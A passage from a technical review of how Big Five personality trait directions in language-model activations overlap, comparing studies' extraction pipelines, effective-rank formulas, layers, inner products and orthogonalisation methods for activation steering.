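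The reported overlaps were also measured before the researchers orthogonalised pairs with overlaps above 0.5, since the matrix still contains an overlap of 0.68. They therefore come from the texts, the model and the difference-of-means formula, not from later processing.

In their later paper, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim used the same extraction pipeline on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B and reported "substantial cosine overlap" among the unmodified directions in both models. Their abstract describes the traits as occupying a "slightly coupled subspace". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the paper prints no second matrix that could show which is more accurate.

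### Low overlap from fictional characters

Frising and Balcells prompted Llama 3.3 70B with each of their 406 character descriptions and asked it to answer ten questions in character. Personality should affect some of the answers, such as one about a difficult decision, and barely affect others, such as a list of the primary colours. For each trait they fitted three regression directions: one from the average activation over the prompt, one from the activation at the prompt's last token, and one from the average activation over the model's reply.

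The paper's figure for layer 18 shows the dot products between these directions. Directions for the same trait were reasonably similar across the three positions, while directions for different traits overlapped little. Other layers showed the same pattern. The text gives no numbers, so the overlaps between different traits could be, for example, 0.02 or 0.15.

The SVD directions showed the opposite pattern. They tended to align across traits but were almost at right angles across token positions. Frising and Balcells suggest that the direction of highest variance contains no information about the traits. The alignment alone is weak evidence for that, because the activations for every trait come from the same characters, at most grouped differently. SVD would probably find much the same direction for all five traits even if that direction did contain trait information.

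Frising and Balcells then ask whether the model encodes personality as several independent factors or as one lower-dimensional structure with small deviations. Their regression directions can't be used to distinguish these possibilities without the correlations among the characters' scores, which anyone could compute from the released dataset. Strong correlations would suggest that the low overlap is due to noise, while weak ones would be consistent with an orthogonal encoding.

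### Ten vectors described as approximately orthogonal

To extract their ten vectors, Feng and colleagues had a stronger language model write five pairs of system prompts for each pole, along with 40 questions. One prompt in each pair was meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. Qwen2.5-7B answered half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and each vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two.

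The suppressing prompts call for the opposite behaviour rather than neutral behaviour. For "consistent", the low pole of openness, one prompt instructs the model to prefer traditional methods and its partner instructs it to prefer novel ones. The vectors for "consistent" and "inventive" should therefore be close to exact opposites, however the model represents openness internally. The prompts alone would produce the strong negative cosines between opposite poles that Feng and colleagues take as confirmation that the vectors are valid.

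The ten vectors form 45 pairs, of which 40 cross from one trait to another. The text gives four of those 40:

| Pair | Overlap | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 | 41° |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 | 51° |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 | 53° |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | 136° |

Other pairs have little overlap, including "inventive" with both "nervous" and "careless". "Approximately orthogonal" may fairly describe a typical pair, but not the four with larger overlaps. The largest of those four overlaps exceeds any in the BIG5-CHAT matrix. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* contrasts Feng's orthogonal vector algebra with the geometric dependence that Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found, but much of that contrast comes from how the two groups describe overlaps of similar size.

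The BIG5-CHAT matrix and Feng's vectors also differ in which traits overlap. In the BIG5-CHAT matrix, extraversion and conscientiousness are almost orthogonal. In Feng's vectors, "outgoing" lies close to "careless", which implies a strongly negative overlap between the same two traits. The four published numbers also limit the possible overlaps for unreported pairs. "Careless" is 136 degrees from "calm" and 51 degrees from "outgoing", so "calm" and "outgoing" must be at least 85 degrees apart, and their overlap can't exceed 0.09. The corresponding overlap in the BIG5-CHAT matrix, between emotional stability and extraversion, is 0.46.

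Feng and colleagues attribute their overlaps to stereotypes in the model's training text, where anxious people appear distracted and calm people appear reliable. That is plausible, but the vectors come from replies the model wrote itself. If Qwen writes chatty replies whenever it is told to be careless, that alone could make the directions for those two traits overlap.

### What an effective rank of 97% allows

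*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits in three model families: the Big Five; the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people by four either-or preferences; and an ad hoc collection. The vectors for the Big Five and the MBTI had an effective rank of 97% to 99% of the maximum, against 85% for the ad hoc set. The researchers conclude that whether traits overlap depends mainly on how carefully psychologists designed the framework, and much less on the model.

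The abstract reports effective rank without giving a formula, and at least three are in use. All three use the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix, which measure how much of the vectors' squared length lies along each principal axis. If five vectors all overlap by the same amount c, one eigenvalue is 1 + 4c and the other four are 1 − c. The first formula, the participation ratio, is then 1/(1 + 4c²) of its maximum. The second divides each eigenvalue by their total to get shares p, and takes the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p). The third does the same with singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues, and gives a higher score because the shares are more even.

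If c = 0.2, for example, one singular value is 1.342 and the other four are each 0.894. The first makes up 0.273 of their sum and the others 0.182 each. The exponential of the entropy of these shares is 4.92, or 98.5% of 5.

| Formula | All overlaps 0.1 | All overlaps 0.2 | Equal overlap that gives 97–99% | BIG5-CHAT matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 96% | 86% | 0.05–0.09 | 58% |
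| Entropy of eigenvalues | 98% | 93% | 0.07–0.13 | 73% |
| Entropy of singular values | 99.6% | 98.5% | 0.16–0.29 | 92% |

Under the third formula, an effective rank of 97% could occur with an overlap of 0.29 between every pair of traits. Even the BIG5-CHAT directions, with overlaps as large as 0.68, would have an effective rank of 92%. The phrase "nearly orthogonal" is justified only if the researchers used the participation ratio or an equally strict formula.

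Effective rank also depends on the number of traits. For n traits with equal overlap c, the participation ratio's share of its maximum is 1/(1 + (n − 1)c²). An overlap of 0.1 gives 96% with five traits but 84% with twenty. If the ad hoc collection was much larger than the other two sets, it could have scored 85% with the same typical overlap as the Big Five. Near-synonyms in the collection, such as "friendly" and "warm", would also lower its score, which would support the researchers' explanation.

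Their explanation can't be complete. Bhandari's group also used the Big Five and found large overlaps, so choosing that framework doesn't guarantee nearly orthogonal vectors.

An average cosine can be as misleading as a single effective rank. The 385 trait directions in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) have a mean cosine of 0.003, yet their first principal component explains 36.6% of the variance, compared with about 0.3% if every component explained an equal share. Positive and negative cosines cancel in this mean, as they do in the BIG5-CHAT average.

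### Models agree more than pipelines do

The evidence within studies suggests that differences between the models are not the main reason for the different results. The four models tabulated by Bhandari and colleagues come from three developers and range from 8 to 24 billion parameters, yet each of the three PCA shares differs by less than six percentage points between models. The framework study found the same range of effective ranks across three model families.

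*Persona Non Grata* (2026), a paper about the safety of models with assigned personalities, also reports overlap matrices for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, averaged over layers. In both, neuroticism opposes the other traits, particularly conscientiousness and extraversion. The two matrices correlate at 0.90, but the sign of neuroticism probably accounts for much of this. If the four overlaps with neuroticism are negative in both models and the other six are mostly positive, the matrices will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise dissimilar. Recomputing the correlation with emotional stability in place of neuroticism would show how much agreement remains.

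Even the pattern of the overlaps differs between studies. Neuroticism points away from the other traits in both *Persona Non Grata* and the BIG5-CHAT matrix, but conscientiousness is among the traits it opposes most in *Persona Non Grata* and the one it opposes least in the BIG5-CHAT matrix. Model family is unlikely to explain the opposite results for extraversion and conscientiousness, because Feng's vectors come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Bhandari's group tested the 14-billion version. The texts are a more likely explanation, since BIG5-CHAT contrasts two prewritten replies to the same remark, while Feng's texts are the model's own interpretation of a one-sided instruction.

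The instructions may also matter because they give the model a persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model is prompted to adopt, and that these differences are consistent across traits and personas. Frising and Balcells measured a model answering as hundreds of different characters, while Feng measured one playing a single extreme at a time. The two studies might therefore have found different directions even if they had used identical formulas.

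The formula, like the texts, is an obvious possible cause of the low overlaps in Frising and Balcells, since theirs is the only one of the three studies to use regression. Nobody has yet run both formulas for all five traits on the same activations and published both matrices. Doing so on either dataset would show how much of the gap between 0.68 and "low cross-talk" disappears when only the formula changes.

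### Changing the training pairs

The closest thing to an experiment on the texts is a fine-tuning study. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights, to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. Each full set had ten adapters, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B. Each adapter started from a written description of its trait, which included an instruction not to vary on the other four.

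The first stage of training taught the model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. Usually, a separate teacher model writes the preferred response and the model being trained writes the rejected one. The responses then differ in the intended trait and in every other way the two models' writing differs. This second difference is the same for all ten adapters. The researchers cancelled it by having the teacher write both responses. They report that this gave cleaner directions, reduced correlations, and helped the raising and lowering adapters move a trait in opposite ways.

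The weights support this account. The researchers joined all of each adapter's weight changes into one vector and compared the ten vectors. Every raising adapter had a negative cosine with the lowering adapter for the same trait, though some adapters for different traits had high cosines. In a PCA of the ten vectors and the unmodified model, the raising and lowering adapters were on opposite sides of the unmodified model in the first four components. Versions of the pipeline in which the teacher had not written both responses did not show this.

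The adapters still shared some change. The last principal component separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters, as one would expect if training had moved every adapter slightly in the same direction. The researchers tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this component, but the adapters lost their traits instead. A control adapter, trained on a description that specified no change in any trait, also changed how often the model apologised for correct answers after a user objected, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

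Cosines between weight changes are not comparable with overlaps in the residual stream. The simplest weight change has the form v xᵀ, which adds a multiple of v to the activations in response to inputs along x. The cosine between two such changes is the cosine between their v vectors times the cosine between their x vectors. If the x vectors are at right angles, two adapters' weight changes have a cosine of zero even when both push activations in exactly the same direction, which is an overlap of 1 in the residual stream.

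## Layer, token position and the choice of inner product

A model's residual stream has a different value after every layer, so a researcher can compute a separate set of five trait directions, with ten pairwise overlaps, for each layer. The published plot of overlaps for Llama 3.3 70B shows one of the model's 80 layers.

### How depth could change an overlap

On a common account of transformers, early layers mostly represent wording, middle layers represent more abstract content, and late layers prepare the next token. If that is right, two traits can overlap for different reasons at different depths. The BIG5-CHAT directions, for example, come from the last token of each reply, which is often a full stop or an exclamation mark. In the first layers, the activation at that token is little more than its embedding. If extraverted and open replies both end in exclamation marks more often than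 their low-trait counterparts, the two directions share a punctuation component. If the directions are otherwise orthogonal, their overlap is 0.5 where the punctuation component is as long as the trait-specific one, and 0.1 at a later layer where the trait-specific one is three times as long. The overlap could rise again near the output if both traits make the same next words more likely.

The evidence for this account is mixed. Poonia and Jain, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, copied activations between runs of a model to find which components carry an assigned persona. They found that the early layers' MLPs, the networks that process each token separately, handled the meaning of the persona words as well as their syntax. Attention in the middle layers then used the result to shape the answer. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*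 (2025) found large differences between personas, including ethical and political outlooks, only in the final third of the layers.

*Personality Vector* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with copies fine-tuned for particular personalities. The cosine similarity between their activations fell steadily with depth, with larger drops after about layer 16 of 32. Some decline is to be expected whichever layers represent personality, because the changes from fine-tuning accumulate across layers.

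All of these results concern how far apart two texts, personas or models lie, which doesn't determine the angle between the directions for two traits. At some layer, high and low texts can be far apart for both extraversion and openness, whether the two directions coincide or meet at a right angle.

Frising and Balcells plot low overlaps between their directions at layer 18 and report low overlaps at other layers too. Layer 18 is less than a quarter of the way through the model, while their directions separated trait adjectives best in the middle to late layers, so the plot shows the overlaps at a depth where the directions are less informative. The agreement between layers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every layer's directions come from the same 406 characters. If noise hides an overlap at layer 18, it probably hides it at other layers too.

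The other studies with detailed overlaps use a single layer or combine layers. A plot of all ten overlaps against depth, with the reliability of the directions at each layer, would replace most of this guesswork. Anyone who has saved activations from every layer could draw it without running the model again.

### The best layer for steering

Feng and colleagues measured steering strength by layer in more detail. They steered Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, at five depths with α = 1 and had a judge score the intended trait from 0 to 100.

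| Steered layer | Average for ten trait poles | Careless | Outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 2.8 | 45.4 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 | 48.3 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 | 56.5 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 63.9 |

Layer 20 was best for eight of the ten poles. The exceptions, "dependable" and "calm", scored above 93 before any steering. "Careless" accounts for nearly half of the jump in the average score between layers 15 and 20, so the average makes the peak look sharper than it is for most traits. In a separate experiment, the "outgoing" vector produced extraversion scores between 80 and 85 at every layer from 18 to 22.

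*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* makes a fairer comparison between layers because it tunes the steering strength, α, at each one. One unit of α is half the distance between the mean high-trait and low-trait activations at that layer, and the researchers raised α until the text stopped being fluent. In open-ended answers, steering generally worked best near the middle of the model. For example, the best layer for raising openness in Gemma-3-12B was 26 of 48. On the questionnaire, they found no clear pattern by layer. Frising and Balcells, whose main test was also a choice among questionnaire statements, saw no systematic difference between injection layers either.

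The best layer for steering is not necessarily the one where the trait directions overlap least. Steering strength depends on how later layers respond to one direction, while overlap compares two directions at the same layer. Neither study used overlap as a criterion when searching for the best layer. Feng's group found that adding the "compassionate" vector changed extraversion by at most 1.2 points at any layer from 18 to 22, but this measures the effect of steering on another trait, not the overlap between directions at those layers.

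An experiment by Bhandari and colleagues shows more directly that steering strength can change while the overlap between trait directions stays the same. They choose one fixed layer per trait by applying a small push on neutral prompts and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. This finds layers where the output is sensitive, whether or not the change relates to personality. They choose a second layer separately for each prompt. In Llama-3-8B, steering at both layers separated high from low ratings by 2.64 points on average, compared with 1.47 with only the fixed layer and 0.98 with only the prompt-dependent layer. All three conditions used the same trait directions, so the overlaps were also the same.

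### Which token

Activations depend on token position as well as layer. Bhandari's group reads the last token of a reply, and Feng's group averages over the reply. Frising and Balcells try an average over the prompt, the last prompt token, and an average over the reply. Their prompt includes the character description, so the prompt average contains activations on the description's words. The last prompt token is identical for every character, so its activation differs between characters only because of the description earlier in the prompt. The reply average also reflects the model's own style and the topic of the question.

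They tested the three versions by asking the model to pick five statements from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. The direction from the prompt average worked most reliably, shifting the choices steadily over the whole range of α. The direction from the reply average gave more gradual but less dependable shifts. The last-token direction did not steer reliably, even though it had separated the adjectives cleanly. A direction that is good for reading a trait can therefore be poor for changing it, and low overlap at the last token is weak evidence about the directions a developer would use.

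### Combining layers

Bhandari and colleagues take a weighted sum of each trait's directions across layers before comparing traits, and they choose the weights separately for each trait. The overlap between two traits' sums can be lower or higher than their overlap at any single layer.

Two traits' directions can overlap less when summed across layers than they do at any single layer. Take two layers, and suppose the unit directions for extraversion and openness overlap by 0.6 at both. Extraversion gets weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and openness gets 0.2 and 0.8. If the directions at one layer are orthogonal to those at the other, the dot product of the sums is 0.6 × (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.192 and each squared length is 0.68. The overlap is then 0.28, less than half its value at either layer. If each trait's direction is the same at both layers, the overlap stays at 0.6.

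The opposite error comes from a component that all traits share. Suppose an upbeat tone contributes 0.2 to every overlap and keeps the same direction at all ten layers, while the rest of each trait direction changes completely from layer to layer. An equal average keeps the tone and shrinks the rest, giving

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 0.71

Both examples are extreme. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so directions in neighbouring layers should be fairly similar. Still, the overlap of 0.68 between extraversion and openness in the BIG5-CHAT matrix can't be assigned to any particular layer, and the overlap at a typical layer may be smaller or larger.

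*Persona Non Grata* averages the cosines instead of the directions. This avoids both errors, but it hides changes of sign. Two traits with a cosine of 0.4 in half the layers and −0.4 in the other half would appear orthogonal.

Reading each trait at its own best layer makes the cosines between traits hard to interpret, because even a single trait's directions at layers 12 and 20 will usually have a cosine below 1. A small cosine between extraversion at layer 12 and openness at layer 20 could therefore be due entirely to the difference in depth. The same problem arises when steering two traits at different layers. The layers in between transform the effect of the first vector before the second is added, so the relevant angle is between the second vector and that transformed effect. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes vectors at every layer but then uses one layer per model for all traits, which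 keeps the cosines comparable but may leave some traits away from their best layer.

### When a few entries dominate

A cosine gives more weight to entries with larger values, and the residual streams of many language models have a few entries far larger than the rest. These entries can distort the cosine if they vary a lot between texts, but subtracting the low-trait mean from the high-trait mean cancels any that are constant.

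A single large entry can raise the cosine similarity of two otherwise unrelated difference vectors from near zero to 0.50. Suppose each vector has 4,096 entries, with 64 in the same position and 1 or −1 at random everywhere else. The random entries contribute almost nothing to the dot product, while the shared entry adds 64² = 4,096. Each squared length is 4,096 + 4,095 = 8,191, so the cosine similarity is about 4,096 / 8,191, or 0.50.

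Researchers can prevent this by standardising the activations, which means subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the large entry also varies 64 times as much as the others, its difference shrinks from 64 to 1 and the overlap nearly vanishes. But if later layers respond strongly to that entry, the two vectors do push the model in a similar way, and standardising hides that similarity.

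Rescaling an axis can create or remove an overlap between two vectors. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is now 9 − 1 = 8 and each squared length is 10, so the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is 37 degrees. Shrinking the first axis by a factor of 3 instead gives a cosine of −0.8 and an angle of 143 degrees.

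Bhandari and colleagues standardise their activations and Feng and colleagues use raw ones, so their overlaps are not on the same scale. Bhandari and colleagues also compute the means and standard deviations separately for each trait, which puts the five directions on slightly different scales. The effect is probably small, since all the texts come from one dataset. Surprisingly, their published formula adds the standardised direction to the unstandardised residual stream without converting it back. If δ is the mean difference in an entry and σ its standard deviation, their vector has the entry δ/σ. The ordinary difference-of-means direction (a pattern) has δ, and a regression direction (a filter) would have δ/σ² if the entries were uncorrelated within each group, so their direction lies between the two.

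Standardising also treats the individual entries as special, even though Elhage and colleagues point out that the whole space could be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would change standardised cosines but not ordinary ones. Replacing the dot product u · v with uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the full covariance matrix of the activations, removes this dependence on rotation and corrects for correlations between entries as well as their variances.

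*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* mainly compares its 385 trait directions using Pearson correlation across their 3,584 entries. Using cosine similarity instead left the pattern of similarities essentially unchanged, and subtracting the average direction made almost no difference to the main result. But Pearson correlation is just cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's average entry. Neither check rescales the entries, so they don't show how standardising would affect the results.

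### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that there is no special reason to prefer the ordinary dot product over other inner products. A model scores each possible next token y by the dot product λ · γ_y, where λ is the final vector in the residual stream and γ_y is a learned output vector for that token. Tripling the first entry of every γ_y and dividing the first entry of λ by 3 leaves every score, and so every probability, the same. But it changes the angles between directions, as in the two-dimensional example, so we can't determine the true angles from the model's output.

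They choose an inner product by asking which concepts ought to be orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change while the other stays fixed. A word can switch from male to female without changing from English to French, for instance. The causal inner product is one that makes such concepts orthogonal, and Park and colleagues estimate it from the covariance matrix C of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. For directions added to the final residual stream, the cosine becomes

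uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu × vᵀCv)

Adding u changes the score of token y by u · γ_y. The formula gives the correlation, across all tokens, between the score changes that u and v produce. If the extraversion and agreeableness directions both raise the scores of "friends", "love" and "wonderful" and lower those of "alone" and "hate", they overlap by this measure even when their ordinary cosine is zero.

It seems possible to vary one Big Five trait in a passage while keeping the other four fixed, which would make the traits causally separable. Their directions should then be orthogonal under the causal inner product. If they aren't, either the extraction picked up something besides the intended trait, or C is a poor estimate of the right inner product for personality.

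The second possibility is serious because the theory concerns the final layer and concepts that a single word can express, such as "king" against "queen", whereas personality shows over many tokens and researchers usually steer it at middle layers. There is also some reason to use ordinary lengths and angles at those layers. Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream according to its ordinary length, so stretching one axis inside the model would generally change its behaviour, unlike the change of units at the output.

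### Directions that depend on the persona

Even with the layer, token and inner product fixed, a trait direction can depend on the character the model is playing. Trait vectors usually come from the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that vectors for the same trait differ between personas, and links this to differences in how steering changes behaviour and how well the vectors work as probes. The researchers warn that vectors taken from the assistant may therefore work less well as the model moves away from that persona.

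Differences that are consistent across traits and personas don't show whether the overlaps between directions change, because they are compatible with at least two geometries. A new persona could rotate all five directions together, which would leave every overlap the same, or it could add the same component to each of five orthogonal directions, which would increase the overlaps.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives an idea of how far a direction can move with context. Its vector is the difference in mean activations between the assistant and five dissimilar roles. The cosine similarity with the English vector was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text, 0.860 for a middle group, and 0.713 (an angle of about 45 degrees) for languages with little. Vectors in the last group were about half as long as those in the first, so estimation noise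 may explain part of the rotation. If two trait directions each moved by 45 degrees, the angle between them could change by up to 90 degrees.

Other directions seem more stable. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trains linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model will choose, and reports a single preference vector that tracks the choices as they shift across prompts and situations. The two findings are compatible, since a vector 45 degrees from the best one for a given persona could still predict choices fairly well. A preference between tasks may also be simpler to represent than assertiveness.

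A changed direction may not be the main obstacle to steering. When Frising and Balcells put a description of an extravert in the prompt, steering had no observable effect on which statements the model picked, at any strength they tried. They had extracted the steering directions from prompts that also contained character descriptions, so the context was similar. The written description appears to have outweighed the added vector.

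## Cross-trait effects and what orthogonalisation achieves

Researchers have tried most of the standard methods for making the five Big Five directions orthogonal, and the unwanted changes in other traits mostly remained. If overlap between the directions caused these cross-trait effects, removing the overlap should have removed them.

### Ways to remove overlap

Take two unit vectors, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation keeps u and subtracts from v its component along u:

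v − 0.6u = (0, 0.8)

Rescaling this to length one gives (0, 1). A third vector would lose its components along both earlier vectors, and so on. The order matters because starting with v would have left v unchanged and turned u by 37 degrees.

Selective orthogonalisation makes the same subtraction only when an overlap exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, v loses its whole component along u, while a pair with an overlap of 0.4 is unchanged. Soft projection subtracts only part of the component. Subtracting half of it turns v into (0.3, 0.8), which still has an overlap of 0.35 with u.

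Symmetric orthogonalisation, named after the chemist Per-Olov Löwdin, treats all the vectors alike. If the rows of D are the unit vectors and G is the matrix of their overlaps, the new vectors are the rows of

D′ = G^(−1/2) D

For this pair, the formula gives u′ = 1.19u − 0.40v and v′ = 1.19v − 0.40u, so each vector moves away from the other by the same angle. The new vectors are the orthogonal set of unit vectors closest to the originals in total squared distance.

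| Method | First vector | Second vector | Overlap left | Turned by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | – |
| Gram–Schmidt | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0° and 37° |
| Soft projection, half | (1, 0) | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.35 | 0° and 16° |
| Symmetric | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0 | 18° each |

### Six conditions in two models

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim tested these methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Condition C0 used the original directions, which overlapped substantially. C1 used symmetric orthogonalisation with G shrunk towards the identity matrix, which should leave some overlap. C2 used Gram–Schmidt, C3 selective orthogonalisation with a threshold of 0.5, C4 soft projection by half above the same threshold, and C5 full symmetric orthogonalisation. They kept the steering strength, layers and decoding settings the same in every condition.

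The researchers steered each model towards the high and low poles of one trait at a time and asked it interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers for all five traits from 1 to 5. Each result is the average rating under high steering minus the average under low steering, so it can range from -4 to 4.

The samples seem to have been small, with each result averaging eight to ten answers to questions about the steered trait. The inventory has 10 items for openness, 9 each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 8 each for extraversion and neuroticism. Nearly all the results for steering openness are multiples of a tenth, and the results for the other traits follow the same pattern, with multiples of a ninth or an eighth.

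In Llama, C5 reduced every overlap to below 10⁻⁸, but steering still changed other traits:

| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | **3.67** | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | **2.89** | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | **3.00** | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | **3.25** | −1.38 |
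| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | **2.90** |

After orthogonalisation, steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. The original vector had changed openness by 3.1 and neuroticism by −3.5. Removing all overlap between the vectors reduced the effect on neuroticism by only about a seventh. Averaged over the five steered traits, the largest cross-trait effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral.

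Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim use these cross-trait effects to reject the hypothesis that the directions are geometrically independent "in a behaviourally meaningful sense". But the C5 vectors are orthogonal by construction, so ratings of the generated text can't show that they aren't. The evidence about geometric independence is the overlaps among the original vectors. The ratings clearly show that removing those overlaps wasn't enough to isolate a trait.

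However, the 1-to-5 scale makes this test insensitive. Many effects are around 3 points out of a possible 4, so steering was already moving answers most of the way across the scale. A method could substantially reduce the underlying effect on neuroticism and still leave the ratings near the same extremes. Repeating the experiment at several lower steering strengths would show whether orthogonalisation reduces cross-trait effects before the ratings saturate.

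### How far the vectors moved

The diagnostics for Llama include "signal retention", which measures how much of each original vector remains after orthogonalisation. It appears to be the cosine between a trait's original and orthogonalised vectors. The last two columns of this table show averages of the absolute sizes of the effects in the paper's full results.

| Condition | Largest overlap left | Signal retention | Mean effect on steered trait | Mean effect on other traits |
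|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, symmetric with shrinkage | Below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 to 0.94 | 3.12 | 2.23 |
| C2, Gram–Schmidt | Below 10⁻⁸ | −1.00 to 0.63 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| C3, selective | 0.466 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 2.94 | 2.19 |
| C4, soft | 0.527 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 2.97 | 2.27 |
| C5, symmetric | Below 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 to 0.94 | 3.14 | 2.18 |

Retention of 0.83 to 0.94 means C5 turned the vectors by only about 20 to 34 degrees. It isn't surprising that the text changed in much the same way, since symmetric orthogonalisation moves the vectors as little as it can.

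C1 was meant to be a softer method, but it also ended with no overlap and has the same retention as C5. The shrinkage must have been negligible, so the two conditions effectively repeat the same experiment. Their results differ by at most 0.25 points in Llama and 0.33 in Ministral, which roughly indicates the noise. The fall in the neuroticism effect from 3.5 to 3.0 is somewhat larger, so part of it may be real.

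The average effect on other traits was also nearly the same whether the method left overlaps of about 0.5 or none. Gram–Schmidt was the exception, reducing the average to 1.61 while changing the steered traits by about as much as before, though two of them moved in the wrong direction. In Ministral, the averages were 1.60 under Gram–Schmidt and 1.75 under C5, so Gram–Schmidt's advantage was much smaller.

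Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim also report a loss of fluency, which they attribute to removing shared components that the model needs for fluent text. Under C3, C4 and C5, the fluency rating for openness fell from 5.0 to around 4.4 with high steering and from 3.8 to around 2.8 with low steering. For extraversion, it fell from 4.9 to 3.8 with high steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 with low steering.

If their explanation is right, methods that remove less of the shared component should cause a smaller loss. But openness lost about as much under C3 and C4, which left a good deal of overlap, as it did under C5. The original ratings come from the group's earlier paper, so part of the drop may reflect a difference between the two experiments. Ratings for unmodified vectors from the same run would show whether it does.

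### Reversed effects under Gram–Schmidt

In Llama, steering towards high conscientiousness with the Gram–Schmidt vectors lowered the conscientiousness rating by 3.00, and steering towards high extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.13. The paper's explanation is that order effects destroyed the meaning of the traits. A simpler explanation may be that the signs of the vectors are arbitrary, but this is an inference from the diagnostics and is not in the paper.

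Textbook Gram–Schmidt can't reverse a vector. It leaves the first vector unchanged, with a retention of 1.00, and every later vector keeps a positive cosine with its original. A retention of −1.00 means that one vector points exactly opposite to its original. The diagnostics list the method as QR, a matrix factorisation that produces the same orthogonal vectors as Gram–Schmidt but can flip the sign of any of them.

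Reversing the signs in the extraversion results gives 2.00 for openness, −0.63 for conscientiousness, 3.13 for extraversion, −0.88 for agreeableness and −2.88 for neuroticism. All of these except agreeableness are within 0.4 of the C5 results. Reversing the signs in the conscientiousness results gives a rise of 3.00 in conscientiousness, a fall of 2.33 in extraversion, and almost no change in openness, agreeableness or neuroticism. That would be the most selective steering of conscientiousness in the Llama experiment.

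Sign reversal may not be the full explanation. The experiment reuses a steering method from Bhandari and colleagues, who check for this kind of error by steering slightly in both directions and seeing which one produces text closer to the high pole. This check may have failed, or the researchers may not have repeated it after orthogonalisation. The diagnostics also don't link the retention values to individual traits, so they can't confirm that conscientiousness and extraversion were the reversed ones.

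A 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, also applied Gram–Schmidt and reports "negligible behavioral change", which it calls a geometry–behaviour gap. But its Big Five vectors had little overlap to remove. If every pair of five vectors has an overlap of 0.1, Gram–Schmidt rotates the last vector by 10 degrees and the others by less. Such small rotations should hardly affect behaviour even if overlap were the only cause of cross-trait effects. The paper's ad hoc traits provide a stronger test because their vectors overlapped more.

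### Why orthogonal vectors can affect the same trait

Calculus shows why zero overlap doesn't guarantee isolation. Let s_j(h) be the average rating for trait j when the activation is h, and let g_j be its gradient, the direction in which the rating rises fastest. For a small steering strength α,

s_j(h + αv_i) ≈ s_j(h) + α g_j · v_i

The cross-trait effect therefore depends on the angle between trait i's steering vector and trait j's gradient. Trait j's own steering vector doesn't appear in the formula. Setting v_i · v_j to zero makes the effect vanish only if g_j is parallel to v_j, and there is no general reason to expect them to be parallel. A difference-of-means vector summarises the training texts, while the gradient depends on how later layers and the judge respond to a change.

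For example, let the steering vectors for traits 1 and 2 be v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and suppose the gradient for trait 2 is g₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The vectors are orthogonal, but one unit of v₁ still raises trait 2 by 0.6, compared with 0.8 for one unit of v₂. To eliminate this first-order effect, we have to remove the component of v₁ along g₂, which gives (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling to unit length. The new vector's dot product with v₂ is −0.6, so in this example the steering vectors cannot be orthogonal if the first is to leave trait 2 unchanged.

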